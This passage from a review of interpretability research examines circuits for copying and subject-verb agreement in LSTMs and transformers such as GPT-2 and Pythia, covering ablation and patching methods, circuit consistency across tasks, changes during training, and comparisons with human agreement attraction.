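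Circuits still had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own frequency band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to their ablation method, because it disappeared when they set activations to zero and was not significant when they replaced them with means. This seems premature, because zero ablation left the three largest models near chance, with almost no above-chance accuracy to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage in those three models was larger, at 4.8 to 6.9 points, but too variable to be significant. The data are about as consistent with a single shared mechanism that adjusts slightly for frequency as with one that does not adjust at all.

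To check whether the procedure would have found two mechanisms if they existed, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. After one cue, the correct answer was a word to copy from the prompt, and after the other it came from a table that the model had to memorise. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, direct ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the memorised table on MLPs.

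In all six, the procedure detected the difference. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and the circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated draws of the same rule. This control shows that the procedure can distinguish mechanisms that are almost completely separate, but it might still fail to distinguish two that share most of their components.

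The results also depend on what the researcher leaves intact when testing a circuit. Many studies preserve everything a selected component sends to later components, including connections the discovery method rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore appear nearly complete because of connections outside it.

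### The same test on agreement

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, again with 75 circuits. The models had to choose between *is* and *are* after six-token prompts in which an attractor of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. The main comparison used three frequency bands with nouns matched for length.

The results were similar to those for copying. The circuits retained 90 to 94 percent of the full models' accuracy on average. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated draws within the same band, and band-specific connections helped on the other bands 94 to 99 percent as much as on their own. Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, as they were for copying, so that difference may be specific to copying.

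Removing a circuit lowered accuracy to below 1 percent. Guessing between two verbs would give 50 percent, so the models were choosing the wrong verb almost every time. They may have matched the verb to the attractor, or the replacement activations may have carried the grammatical number of a different subject. Every prompt had an attractor that differed in number from the subject. Prompts with matching attractors could have separated these explanations, because a model that follows the attractor would get them right.

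For each of five models, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the circuits' advantage on their own band with the advantage under every shuffling of the band labels. Three labels can be ordered six ways within each draw, so three draws give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 arrangements. In the 410-million-parameter model, the true arrangement gave the largest advantage, so p = 1/216, or about 0.005. Testing five models creates five chances of a false positive, and correcting for this multiplies the p-value by five, to 0.023. No other model's advantage was significant after the correction.

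That advantage was 1.9 percentage points, and it fell to 0.2 points with zero ablation. But the two ablation methods did not differ significantly when compared directly (p = 0.22), so Bayat Makou and colleagues do not attribute the drop to the ablation method here.

Searching for important heads involves many more tests. In a model with 144 heads, testing each at the 5 percent level would produce about seven false positives if none of the heads mattered. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Bayat Makou and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Testing the heads that remain significant on new items is still worthwhile, because the largest measured effects are partly due to chance in the items used to find them.

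### Consistency and specificity

A circuit that appears in every run may still reveal little about agreement if the same components appear for every other task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested for such overlap in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models and six tasks. The tasks included addition, GPT-2's name task and science exam questions, but not agreement. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10 percent of components with the highest estimated importance. A task's circuit was the set of components selected for at least half of its prompts.

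They define consistency as the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated a task's own circuit, ablated the circuits of the other five tasks, and subtracted the average loss of accuracy in the second case from the loss in the first. They did this with two of the gradient methods for ranking components:

| Components | Ranking method | Median consistency | Average specificity |
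|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Individual neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

For most tasks, ablating the task's circuit of heads and MLPs did more damage than ablating the same number of random heads and MLPs, which is the usual control. But ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLPs that may do general work for any task. A researcher who has found an agreement circuit should therefore compare it with circuits for other tasks as well as with random components.

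The low consistency of neurons is compatible with agreement circuits of about 200 neurons, like those Arora and colleagues found. Ten percent of these models' neurons is at least 23,000, so a shared 4 percent of that is still around a thousand neurons. Agreement prompts from one template are also more alike than exam questions, which makes the findings easier to reconcile. In Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder features gave much the same results as neurons, so switching to features did not solve the problem of low consistency.

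The choice of ranking method made a surprisingly large difference. For heads and MLPs, the overlap between the two methods' circuits for the same task was 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between circuits for different tasks found with integrated gradients. A low overlap between two published agreement circuits could therefore easily come from differences between the methods rather than between the models.

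### When one dataset needs several circuits

Averaging over prompts can also combine separate mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with prompts about which object is in which box, then extracted one circuit from the mixture. In Llama 3.1 8B, this circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box prompts. But a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box prompts, and one found on the box prompts alone scored 0.12 on addition. High faithfulness on a mixture of prompts therefore doesn't show that they share a mechanism.

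Even within a single task, a circuit found on one set of prompts may not work on another. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. They counted a failure only if faithfulness fell by more than it varied when they resampled the test prompts. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. The median overlap between circuits in these three groups was 0.54, 0.55 and 0.45, so measuring overlap would have been a poor substitute for testing transfer.

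The 136 pairs are not independent results. The box task contributed 101 of them, and many variants appear in several pairs. The finding that fewer than a third of pairs transferred in both directions therefore mostly reflects the box task. In sequence completion, a copying task, all nine pairs transferred in both directions, in line with the copying results from Pythia.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter most for each one, then extracting a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, 87 to 100 percent of the prompts were in groups consisting mostly of one variant. The circuits from these groups clearly separated the variants in four of the seven pairs, while circuits from random groups separated them in two. For the other pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than random. Such groups are useful hypotheses, but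 a researcher would still have to test them on new prompts. For agreement, it seems simpler to start with the templates, extract a circuit from each and test it on the others.

### Models as a sample

A claim about one trained model requires data only from that model. But interpretability researchers usually hope to learn about language models in general, and Trott argues that they should then treat the models they study as a sample from a population. For a general claim, the eleven models in von der Malsburg and Padó's attraction study count as at most eleven independent units, however many sentences each model is tested on.

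The sample also has to be able to represent the population. Nine seeds of one Pythia size can support a claim about other seeds of that size, but not about Llama. In his study of heads that attend to the previous token, Trott included the seed as a random intercept and found that larger models developed these heads earlier. This result is based on 36 training runs, but only four model sizes from one family. He adds that the models available to researchers are not a representative sample of possible models, because developers release them for their own research or commercial reasons.

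Pooling results from several models can also create correlations that don't exist within any of them. Across their 75 copying circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between a circuit's size, as a fraction of the model, and the share of its connections that appeared in every condition, but the average correlation within individual models was 0.01. The smallest model had large circuits with mostly shared connections, while the largest had small circuits with few shared ones, and this difference between models produced the pooled correlation. When a correlation disappears or reverses within groups, it is called Simpson's paradox, and it affected 47 of the 80 pairs of measures used to relate circuit structure to behaviour. A pooled correlation of this kind depends on only five data points, one for each model, even when all 75 circuits are plotted.

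## The circuits found for subject-verb agreement

To predict *are* in *The keys to the cabinet are* for the right reason, a network has to represent that *keys* is plural, carry that information past *to the cabinet*, and use it to choose *are* over *is*. LSTMs and transformers differ most in how they carry the subject's number. An LSTM has to hold it in memory while processing the words in between, whereas a transformer can leave it at the position of *keys* until an attention head copies it to the position where the model predicts the verb.

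### Two memory units in an LSTM

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, took the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia and set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn. They measured accuracy on 600 sentences per condition. Only two units, numbers 776 and 988, consistently brought accuracy down to about chance when the subject and the attractor differed in number:

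| Beginning | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |

("Little change" means a fall of less than 10 points.) Unit 988 matters only for singular subjects and unit 776 only for plural ones. Neither matters in *The boy greets*, because at least ten other units also carry number over short distances. Those other units switch to the number of each new noun, so they don't help when an attractor comes between the subject and the verb.

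Ablating unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 percent on natural sentences from Wikipedia, but ablating unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect. A researcher who used only natural text would have missed unit 988.

Each LSTM unit has a memory cell, and two gates with values between 0 and 1 control how the cell changes at each word:

new cell = forget gate × old cell + input gate × candidate value

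Despite its name, a forget gate of 1 means that the cell keeps its contents. If the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0 at *cars*, the cell does not change, regardless of the grammatical number of *cars*. The two number units come close to this. Each unit's input gate opens at a subject with the number that the unit tracks and is nearly shut by the attractor, while its forget gate stays high until the verb.

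Some part of the network has to control when the gates open and close. Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict from the network's activity how deeply each word is embedded in the sentence, and unit 1150 had one of the highest weights. Its activity stays high from the subject to the verb, even across another noun and verb, then drops. It also has unusually strong connections to both number units, positive to the forget gates and negative to the input gates, a combination that protects a stored number. The evidence for this "syntax unit" is less direct than for the number units. Ablating a group of syntax units together lowered accuracy on sentences with an attractor, but ablating unit 1150 alone did not have the large effect that ablating a number unit did.

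Lakretz and colleagues also noticed that the number units almost always held the subject's number correctly, even when the network chose the wrong verb form. They suggested that the short-range units cause these errors by adding the attractor's number at the output, but they did not test this. If they are right, the circuit that carries the subject's number is not the source of agreement attraction in this network.

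### Predicting errors in nested sentences

The number units can track only one subject at a time. In *The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers*, they track the outer subject, *boys*, until its verb, *know*. But they are also needed for the inner subject, *father*, because *tree* separates it from its verb, *watches*. The network should therefore get the outer verb right and the inner verb wrong, whereas an explanation based on distance predicts the opposite, because the outer verb is farther from its subject.

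Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues tested this in Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). They first checked that more than one network had the mechanism. In all 20 of their Italian LSTMs, ablating fewer than four units reduced accuracy to chance for plural subjects with singular attractors.

They then varied two factors. The first was whether the second subject and its verb came between the first subject and its verb, as in the example, or after them, as in *The son says that the friend next to the boy knows*, where the first verb has already freed the number units. The second was whether the second subject stood right before its verb, so that the short-range units might be enough, or was separated from it by a phrase with another noun.

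The main network made almost no errors when one subject-verb pair followed the other. When a short pair was nested inside the other, it made more errors but still did better than chance. When the inner pair was long and the two subjects differed in number, it got the inner verb wrong more than half the time. If it had only lost track of the inner subject, its accuracy would have been about chance. The below-chance score suggests that it was using the outer subject's number, as the recordings from the top number unit showed.

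Lakretz and colleagues then asked whether people have a similarly limited mechanism. Sixty-one Italian students read sentences one word at a time and reported violations. As predicted, when the grammatical subjects differed in number, the students missed more violations on the inner verb than on the outer one. Lakretz and colleagues also predicted that lengthening the inner pair would make this worse. The students made more errors on long inner pairs, but the interaction was not significant. The students also stayed above chance where the network fell below it, though only just (p = 0.028).

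This work is a good example of how to test a circuit claim. The researchers found the units using simple sentences, predicted what such a small memory could not do, and tested the prediction on new sentences where a rival explanation predicted a different result. The prediction held for the network. The evidence for people is mixed, since the first result fits a limited memory but the above-chance performance is evidence against a memory exactly like the LSTM's.

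### Single neurons in GPT-2

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, looked for agreement neurons in transformers, mainly in five sizes of GPT-2. They began with a behavioural measure called the total effect, which is the relative change in the odds of the two verb forms when the subject changes number. For the invented model from earlier, with log-odds L = aS + bA + c, the total effect works out as

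e^(2a) − 1.

The attractor's effect b cancels out because a plural attractor makes the correct verb less likely after a singular subject and more likely after a plural one, and the measure combines the two. With a = 3, the total effect is about 402 whether the attractor is singular or plural, and however strong the attraction is.

In GPT-2, phrases containing an attractor lowered the total effect, while adverbs raised it. Distance can't explain the difference, because *openly and deliberately* puts as many words between subject and verb as *behind the cars*. The number of the noun in a prepositional phrase didn't significantly change the total effect, but the formula for that effect predicts this even for a model with strong attraction. When Finlayson and colleagues separated singular from plural subjects, they did find attraction. The preference for the correct verb was stronger when the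 attractor matched the subject in number.

To locate the mechanism, Finlayson and colleagues set one neuron at a time to the activation it would have had if the subject had been plural instead of singular, or vice versa. When the verb directly followed the subject, the effects of the top neurons grew towards the last layers. When even one adverb came between them, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. They conclude that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent.

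The layout of a transformer suggests a simpler explanation. In *The athlete confuses*, the model predicts the verb at the position of *athlete*, so number information there can affect the verb up to the last layer. In *The athlete gently confuses*, the model predicts the verb at *gently*, so number information that is still at *athlete* in the last layer can no longer reach it. If the measured neurons were those at the subject's position, this difference alone could produce both patterns. The model may register number and select verbs in much the same way in both sentences, with an extra step in the second to carry the number to *gently*.

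Attention heads would have to perform that step, but applying the same swap to heads in GPT-2 Small produced no consistent pattern. Finlayson and colleagues thought the small effects might be noise.

### Features and heads

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) adapted the same sentences for Pythia-70M and looked for circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Fewer than 100 units in these circuits accounted for most of the model's preference for the correct verb, whereas accounting for half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Arora and colleagues later traced much of that gap to the choice of which MLP activations to count as neurons. *RelP* (2025) used the same model and features to test its faster method of ranking components.

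Marks and colleagues labelled the features in a small circuit for choosing *do* or *does* after *The athlete that the managers like* and similar openings. Some features detect the main subject's number and promote matching verbs generally. Others detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase and help carry the subject's number to the end of it. More than 85 percent of the circuit's features also appear in the circuit for prepositional phrases. The circuit for adjacent subjects and verbs overlaps less, but it contains many of the same number detectors and verb promoters. This fits the idea that the circuits share a mechanism, with an extra step when a clause or phrase separates the subject from its verb.

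However, the labelled circuit recovers only about a fifth of the model's preference (a faithfulness of 0.21), because Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to keep the number of features manageable. Some of the circuit's 86 units are also reconstruction errors, which have no interpretation.

Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, shows how the choice of sentences can undermine a circuit claim. The basic task was to continue *Alice* with *walks* rather than *walk*. A circuit of 12 attention heads reached 65 percent accuracy, close to the full model's 70. But every subject in this task was singular, so a component that always favours singular verbs would also do well. With plural subjects such as *Alice and Bob*, an expanded circuit of 23 heads reached 53 percent, barely better than guessing, while the full model reached 88. Several other conditions did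 not test number. For example, the correct verb after *Alice does not* is *walk*, as it would be after *They do not*. Africa is sceptical of conclusions from the poorly performing circuits and suspects that the greedy search missed heads that work only in combination.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao, Boguraev, Pimentel and Mahowald describe a much more complete circuit in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026). Their main model is Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers with eight attention heads each. The sentences follow the pattern of *The guard near the doctors* and are built from 16 nouns for people and six prepositions. Half have singular attractors and half have plural ones. Every noun is a single token in both its singular and plural forms. The verbs are the singular *is*, *was* and *has* and the plural *are*, *were* and *have*. They used 400 pairs to find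 the circuit and another 192 to evaluate it.

For the heads, they ablated and patched each one at the last word before the verb. For the neurons, they combined the RelP ranking with a few neurons they had picked by hand, because these wrote number information in the direction that a later layer used. That gave 21 candidates. They then removed three whose loss made almost no difference:

| Job | Components | Activity |
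|---|---|---|
| Register the number | 10 neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12 | High for plural nouns, near zero for singular nouns and other words |
| Carry it to the last word | Head 7 in layer 13 (L13 H7) | Output differs between singular and plural subjects |
| Select the verb | 3 neurons at the last word, in layer 14 | Promote the correct verb form |
| Oppose the selection | 5 neurons at the last word, in layers 14 and 15 | Promote the wrong form or suppress the correct one |

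The subject neurons do not fire for singular subjects, so this part of the circuit marks *singular* only by the absence of a plural signal. One neuron in layer 5 had an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on words that are not nouns.

The five opposing neurons are surprising, but they are clearly active in the computation, since ablating all five increased the agreement gap by 24.7 percent. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) had reported that, when subject and verb are adjacent, some neurons strongly favour the correct form while a much larger number weakly oppose it.

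The full model's agreement gap is 3.48. Ablating the circuit lowers it to 0.76, so the circuit is (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48, or 78 percent, necessary. Patching in the circuit's activations from the sentence with the other subject changes the gap to −2.29. The source sentence's gap is −3.48, so the circuit is (3.48 + 2.29)/6.96, or 83 percent, sufficient. The head alone is 67 percent necessary and 68 percent sufficient, so the 18 neurons add 11 points of necessity and 15 of sufficiency.

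Yao and colleagues present this as only part of the model's agreement mechanism. Another head, L15 H2, and neurons at the preposition also carry some of the number information. They also left out the first MLP layer, because ablating it at the subject damaged the model's predictions much more broadly. They suspect this layer first computes the subject's number. If so, the ten "plural detectors" amplify an existing signal.

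Within the part of the model they considered, though, the circuit seems to be missing little. Ablating every MLP neuron in the relevant layers and positions, along with the head, raises necessity only from 78 to 83 percent, even though that is about 6,000 times as many neurons. When they left the circuit unchanged and replaced the other neurons' activations with those from sentences whose subjects had the opposite number, the gap was 3.54, almost the same as before.

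Distributed alignment search found a single direction in the head's output that scored about 71 percent on both measures, slightly more than the whole head. The other 255 dimensions barely matter, so one number, the output's component along that direction, captures nearly all of the head's effect on agreement in these sentences.

### The same behaviour from a changing circuit

Pythia-1b learned agreement within the first 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, but its circuit kept changing long afterwards. At step 2,000, the most important head was L15 H7, followed by L15 H2. Here are the scores of the two leading heads, where each score is the lower of necessity and sufficiency:

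| Training step | L15 H7 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | not in the top five |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 41.1% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 67.1% |

The number of neurons needed at the subject also fell. Yao and colleagues estimated that reaching 50 percent on both measures took the 555 top-ranked neurons at step 2,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 31 at the end. Of the 21 at step 18,000, 18 were still in the final set, so most of these neurons remained in the set while the heads changed.

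To find out which head each neuron worked through, the researchers patched the neuron while holding one head's input from it fixed. Any effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, most of the neurons' effects went through L15 H7, but by the end, most of the same neurons' effects went through L13 H7.

The analysis was repeated on ten training runs of Pythia-410m. In eight of them, the estimated number of neurons fell from between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end. In the other two, training was suddenly disrupted, and the count jumped when that happened. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs, and the top three heads changed in all of them. The claim that L13 H7 carries the subject's number therefore applies only to one model at one stage of training, though there is much broader support for the claim that a few late heads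 carry it.

### New sentences and one clear failure

All the sentences used to find the circuit had the same structure, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking patching results on different words, templates and distractors. Yao and colleagues did so unusually thoroughly:

| Test sentences | Sufficiency |
|---|---|
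| *The guard near the doctors* (original type) | 83% |
| The same type with 13 new subject nouns | 82% |
| The same type with 36 new verb pairs | 85% |
| *The guard that liked the doctor* | 89% |
| *The guard that the doctor liked* | 80% |
| *The guard* | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 82% |
| *At the office, the guard near the doctors* | 85% |
| *The guard near the doctors often* | 42% |

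The sentences beginning *At the office* test whether the head merely copies the number of the first noun. That noun, *office*, is always singular, yet patching the circuit from a sentence with *guards* still switches the verb. This result would also fit a simpler rule than finding the subject, such as using the first noun after the comma. The sentences are also all in English, whereas *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* patches heads in several languages.

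The circuit clearly fails only when an adverb is added. Putting *often* before the verb halves sufficiency, and after the patch the model still favors the original verb on average, with a gap of 0.56. Without the patch, the model handles these sentences well, with a gap of 3.70, slightly larger than when there is no adverb. Other components must therefore do much of what the circuit does in other sentences.

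Yao and colleagues suggest that the verb-selecting neurons may be specific to predictions right after a noun phrase. This is consistent with the circuit working after *The guard that the doctor liked*, which ends in a verb but is a noun phrase as a whole, with the main verb coming next.

Alternatively, L13 H7 itself may matter less at the adverb. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by patching only the head in sentences with *often* and measuring its effect on the verb and the activity of the neurons after it. If the head still has a large effect but the eight known neurons barely respond, the model is using different neurons to select the verb. If the head has little effect, the model is carrying the number by another route.

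### The attractors that the tests left out

The relative-clause results don't show whether the circuit resists plural attractors in more complicated sentences, because every attractor in those two templates is singular. The templates include *The guards that liked the doctor* but not *The guard that liked the doctors*, which has a singular subject and a plural attractor. That combination produced 50 of the 63 errors in Bock and Miller's experiment. The clauses also use past-tense verbs like *liked*, which have the same form after singular and plural subjects. Because the inner verb requires no agreement, the templates can't test the kind of interference that Lakretz and colleagues found in LSTMs.

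Some of the Wikipedia sentences have a singular subject and a plural attractor, such as *The influence of the churches is*. But Yao and colleagues report a single score for all 80 sentences, so a weakness on these could go unnoticed.

The original sentences include plural attractors, which seem to matter. After step 2,000, the number of pairs Pythia-1b failed rose from 2 to 10 out of 192, and all 10 had mismatching attractors. Ten pairs are too few to say much about, but the increase came as the model moved from one head to another. The necessity and sufficiency scores can't show whether the new route is more susceptible to attraction.

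These scores can't show whether a head carries only the subject's number or blends in some of the attractor's, because they measure only the effect of the subject. Whenever Yao and colleagues patch the circuit, the source sentence has a subject of the opposite number. In the invented model, the agreement gap averaged over balanced attractors also equals a, whatever the value of b. The finding that the head uses a single direction doesn't rule out a blend either, because a plural attractor could move the signal partway towards plural along that direction.

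The paper does not report the swap between attractors described earlier, which would patch L13 H7 in *The guard near the doctors* with its output from *The guard near the doctor*. Running this test on the ten failed pairs as well would show whether the attractor's effect on this head accounts for the model's mistakes.

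## Agreement attraction as a test of agreement circuits

Agreement attraction shows that something besides the subject's number influences a model's choice of verb, either inside the agreement circuit or alongside it. The size of the effect in each condition gives clues about the source of that influence.

### The human pattern and its explanations

The standard data come from reading experiments that Wagers, Lau and Phillips published in 2009. Every item had eight versions, which varied the grammatical number of the subject and of the attractor, and whether the verb agreed with the subject. In one experiment, 46 people read sentences like *The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed*. In another, 60 people read sentences like *The marines who the officer want to promote*, where the attractor, *marines*, comes before *officer*, the subject of *want*.

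In both experiments, a mismatching attractor made reading faster when the subject was singular and the verb was wrongly plural, but had little or no effect after plural subjects or when the verb was correct.

Some of these missing effects may be real but small. Von der Malsburg and Padó acknowledge this possibility, citing a 2024 paper on attraction in grammatical sentences. They add that few researchers have tested plural subjects with singular verbs, and that two studies of speech found attraction after plural subjects. A model that shows weak attraction after plural subjects may therefore still resemble people.

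Some theories attribute attraction to faulty encoding, in which the reader registers the subject's number wrongly before reaching the verb. In one version, the plural feature of *cabinets* spreads to the whole phrase *the key to the cabinets*. An early error should slow readers down at *was* as much as it speeds them up at *were*, but Wagers and colleagues did not find this. The spreading version also predicts no attraction from *marines*, because it is not part of the phrase *the officer*.

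Wagers and colleagues preferred mistaken retrieval as the explanation. On their account, the reader predicts the verb's number from the subject and searches memory only if the prediction fails. At *were*, the reader searches for a noun that is both a subject and plural. *Key* matches only as a subject and *cabinets* only as a plural, so the reader sometimes retrieves *cabinets* and misses the error. At *was*, the prediction succeeds, so the reader doesn't search. In 2019, Hammerly and colleagues proposed a third explanation, that readers are biased towards judging sentences grammatical.

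### The same errors inside a transformer

A transformer that processes text from left to right cannot make some of the errors that these theories allow. In *The key to the cabinets*, the vector at *key* contains nothing about *cabinets*, which comes later. An encoding error has to arise at a later word, for example if the vector at *cabinets* represents the whole phrase and mixes the grammatical numbers of the two nouns. In *The marines who the officer*, the attractor *marines* comes before the subject *officer*, so it can affect the vector at *officer*.

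*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao, 2023) shows that BERT, which reads the words on both sides of a position, encodes the subject's number linearly. The encoding starts at the subject and reaches the verb's position by the final layer, and changing it predictably affects the verb. In an attraction error, a plural attractor might have pushed the encoding of a singular subject partway towards plural.

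In a retrieval error, an attention head at the word before the verb would give some weight to *cabinets* and copy its number. But the verb cannot serve as the retrieval cue, as it does in the human theory, because the model assigns probabilities to *was* and *were* before either appears in its input. The head can therefore favor subjects, but it cannot use the verb's number to favor plural ones.

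Ryu and Lewis (2021) reported that attention in a specialised GPT-2 head fits the retrieval account of human memory. In *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, Timkey and Linzen (2023) objected that even the smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, which would mean 144 retrievals per word. They built a recurrent network with a single attention head and tested it on sentences like *The drawer with the handles really open* and *The drawer with the knife really cuts*. Attractors that matched the verb in number (*handles*) or in meaning (*knife*) drew attention away from *drawer*. When the verb violated both constraints, the two effects added up, as they do in people.

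In GPT-2, by contrast, one head showed interference from number but not from meaning, and another showed the reverse. A circuit with only one of these heads would miss one of the two kinds of interference. Timkey and Linzen also measured attention from the verb, which a model computes only when processing the verb, so that attention cannot have caused the verb's own surprisal. A researcher needs the attention from the preceding word to explain the surprisal.

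### Why the wrong verb changes more

Arehalli and Linzen (2024) simulated six human experiments in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, extending a 2020 paper that also had mixed results. Their LSTMs reproduced the stronger attraction from plural nouns than from singular ones, but not the human tendency to make more errors when the attractor is in a prepositional phrase than when it is in a relative clause. GPT-2 made fewer errors overall than the LSTMs, but its error pattern was not consistently more humanlike.

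On the relative clauses from Wagers and colleagues, a mismatching attractor lowered the LSTMs' surprisal by 0.41 at wrong verbs but raised it by only 0.09 at correct ones. Arehalli and Linzen conclude that the process behind the errors must have access to the verb's number, so faulty encoding cannot be the whole cause. Their conclusion seems too strong, because the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 produces the same asymmetry by itself.

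In the invented model, the log-odds are 4.5 after *The key to the cabinet* and 2.5 after *The key to the cabinets*. If either *is* or *are* is certain to come next, the plural attractor lowers the probability of *is* from 98.9 to 92.4 percent, which adds 0.1 bits of surprisal. It raises the probability of *are* from 1.1 to 7.6 percent, which removes 2.8 bits. Both changes come from the same shift in log-odds, which occurs before the verb appears, but the change in surprisal is 28 times as large for the wrong verb, *are*, as for *is*.

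For small shifts, the ratio of the two effects equals the odds of the correct verb. The LSTMs' ratio of about 4.6 would result if they gave the correct form four or five times the probability of the wrong one. On another set of sentences, the effects were −1.09 and +0.69, which would fit much lower odds for the correct verb. Comparing the ratio with the odds for each item would test this explanation.

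The original argument holds for all-or-nothing errors. If a reader completely mistakes the subject's number on some trials, *was* becomes as surprising on those trials as *were* usually is, and the two average effects are equal.

### Eleven transformers on the human materials

Von der Malsburg and Padó tested models from the GPT, Bloom, XGLM and Gemma 3 families, with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. They used all eight versions of the materials from the human experiments, 192 sentences with prepositional phrases and 384 with object relative clauses.

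With prepositional phrases, all eleven models showed attraction where people do, with an average effect of 2.4 bits. Nine also showed it at wrong verbs after plural subjects, but the average there was only 0.4 bits. There was no reliable average effect at correct verbs.

These numbers rule out all-or-nothing errors as the main cause. If the models had completely mistaken the subject's number in about 16 percent of the singular items, the average agreement gap would have shrunk by the observed amount, but the surprisal of *was* would also have risen by about 1.1 bits. It fell by 0.1. The attractor seems to weaken the preference for the correct verb a little in many sentences.

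Results for the relative clauses were much less consistent. Most models showed the human effect, but the three XGLM models did not. After plural subjects, the correct verb was easier for ten of the eleven models to predict when the attractor mismatched, the opposite of attraction. No model reproduced the whole human pattern, and the two Gemma 3 models, which include the largest tested, differed from it most. Von der Malsburg and Padó conclude that current transformers do not explain how people process agreement.

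They believed nobody had tested transformers on this construction, but Arehalli and Linzen had already tested GPT-2 on the same relative clauses. GPT-2 showed no significant attraction overall, though it did for singular subjects alone.

It is hard to know how much of the difference is due to relative clauses themselves, because the verbs and the attractor's position also differed. The first experiment used *was* and *were* after an adverb, with the attractor between subject and verb. The second used verbs like *want* directly after the subject, with the attractor before both. The regressions also lacked random slopes, so the smaller effects may be less reliable.

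### Does the attractor's form matter?

A model might respond to an attractor's grammatical number or only to its form. The two can differ because of syncretism, where one form serves several cases or numbers. In German, *die Demonstrationen* can be a subject or an object, while *den Demonstrationen*, which is dative, cannot be a subject. German speakers make more agreement errors after *die* than after *den*.

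Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, looked for such effects in four languages, measuring surprisal with one GPT-2-style model per language. The middle columns show how much a plural attractor changed the surprisal of a wrongly plural verb:

| Language | Ambiguous case form | Unambiguous case form | More attraction in people with ambiguous forms? |
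|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0 | −0.5 | Yes |
| German | −0.6 | −0.7 | Yes |
| Russian | −0.5 | 0.0 | Yes |
| Turkish | −0.6 | −0.7 | No |

Turk and Neu describe German as a successful replication in their abstract, but the German model shows no reliable effect of syncretism. The Turkish result matches the human one, but the standard errors are 1.2 and 0.9, so the data do not establish that the Turkish model shows attraction at all.

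The English result has a simpler explanation. The materials compare *the statue in the elves' garden* with *the statue in the elf's gardens*. The ambiguous noun, *gardens*, is also next to the verb, so a model that gave some weight to the nearest noun would produce the same difference without any sensitivity to case.

Russian offers a better test of whether a plural detector responds to a noun's form or its number. *Večerinki* can be genitive singular ("of the party") or nominative plural ("parties"). Russian speakers make more agreement errors after the genitive singular *večerinki* than after the genitive plural *večerinok*. The model showed almost no sign of this pattern. A detector that responded only to form should be active on the singular *večerinki*, so the surprisal results suggest that the model has used context to resolve the noun's number by the time it predicts the verb. Recording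 the detectors' activations would test this directly.

### From frequent verbs to nearest nouns to subjects

Attraction also changes during training. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) followed ten training runs for each Pythia size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In these runs, the early preference for singular verbs mentioned above appeared with *is* and *are*, and *are* is less than half as common as *is* in the training text.

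Between about training steps 128 and 512, the models began to make verbs agree with the nearest noun. With plural attractors, accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects and fell sharply for singular ones. It improved in every condition only later. The models went through the same phases on other verbs, but with singular and plural reversed, because the plural forms of those verbs are more common. For example, *know* is about 12 times as frequent as *knows*.

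In the equation L = aS + bA + c, the constant c dominates first, then the attractor's effect b, and finally the subject's effect a. A model gets all four conditions right once a is larger than b plus the absolute value of c.

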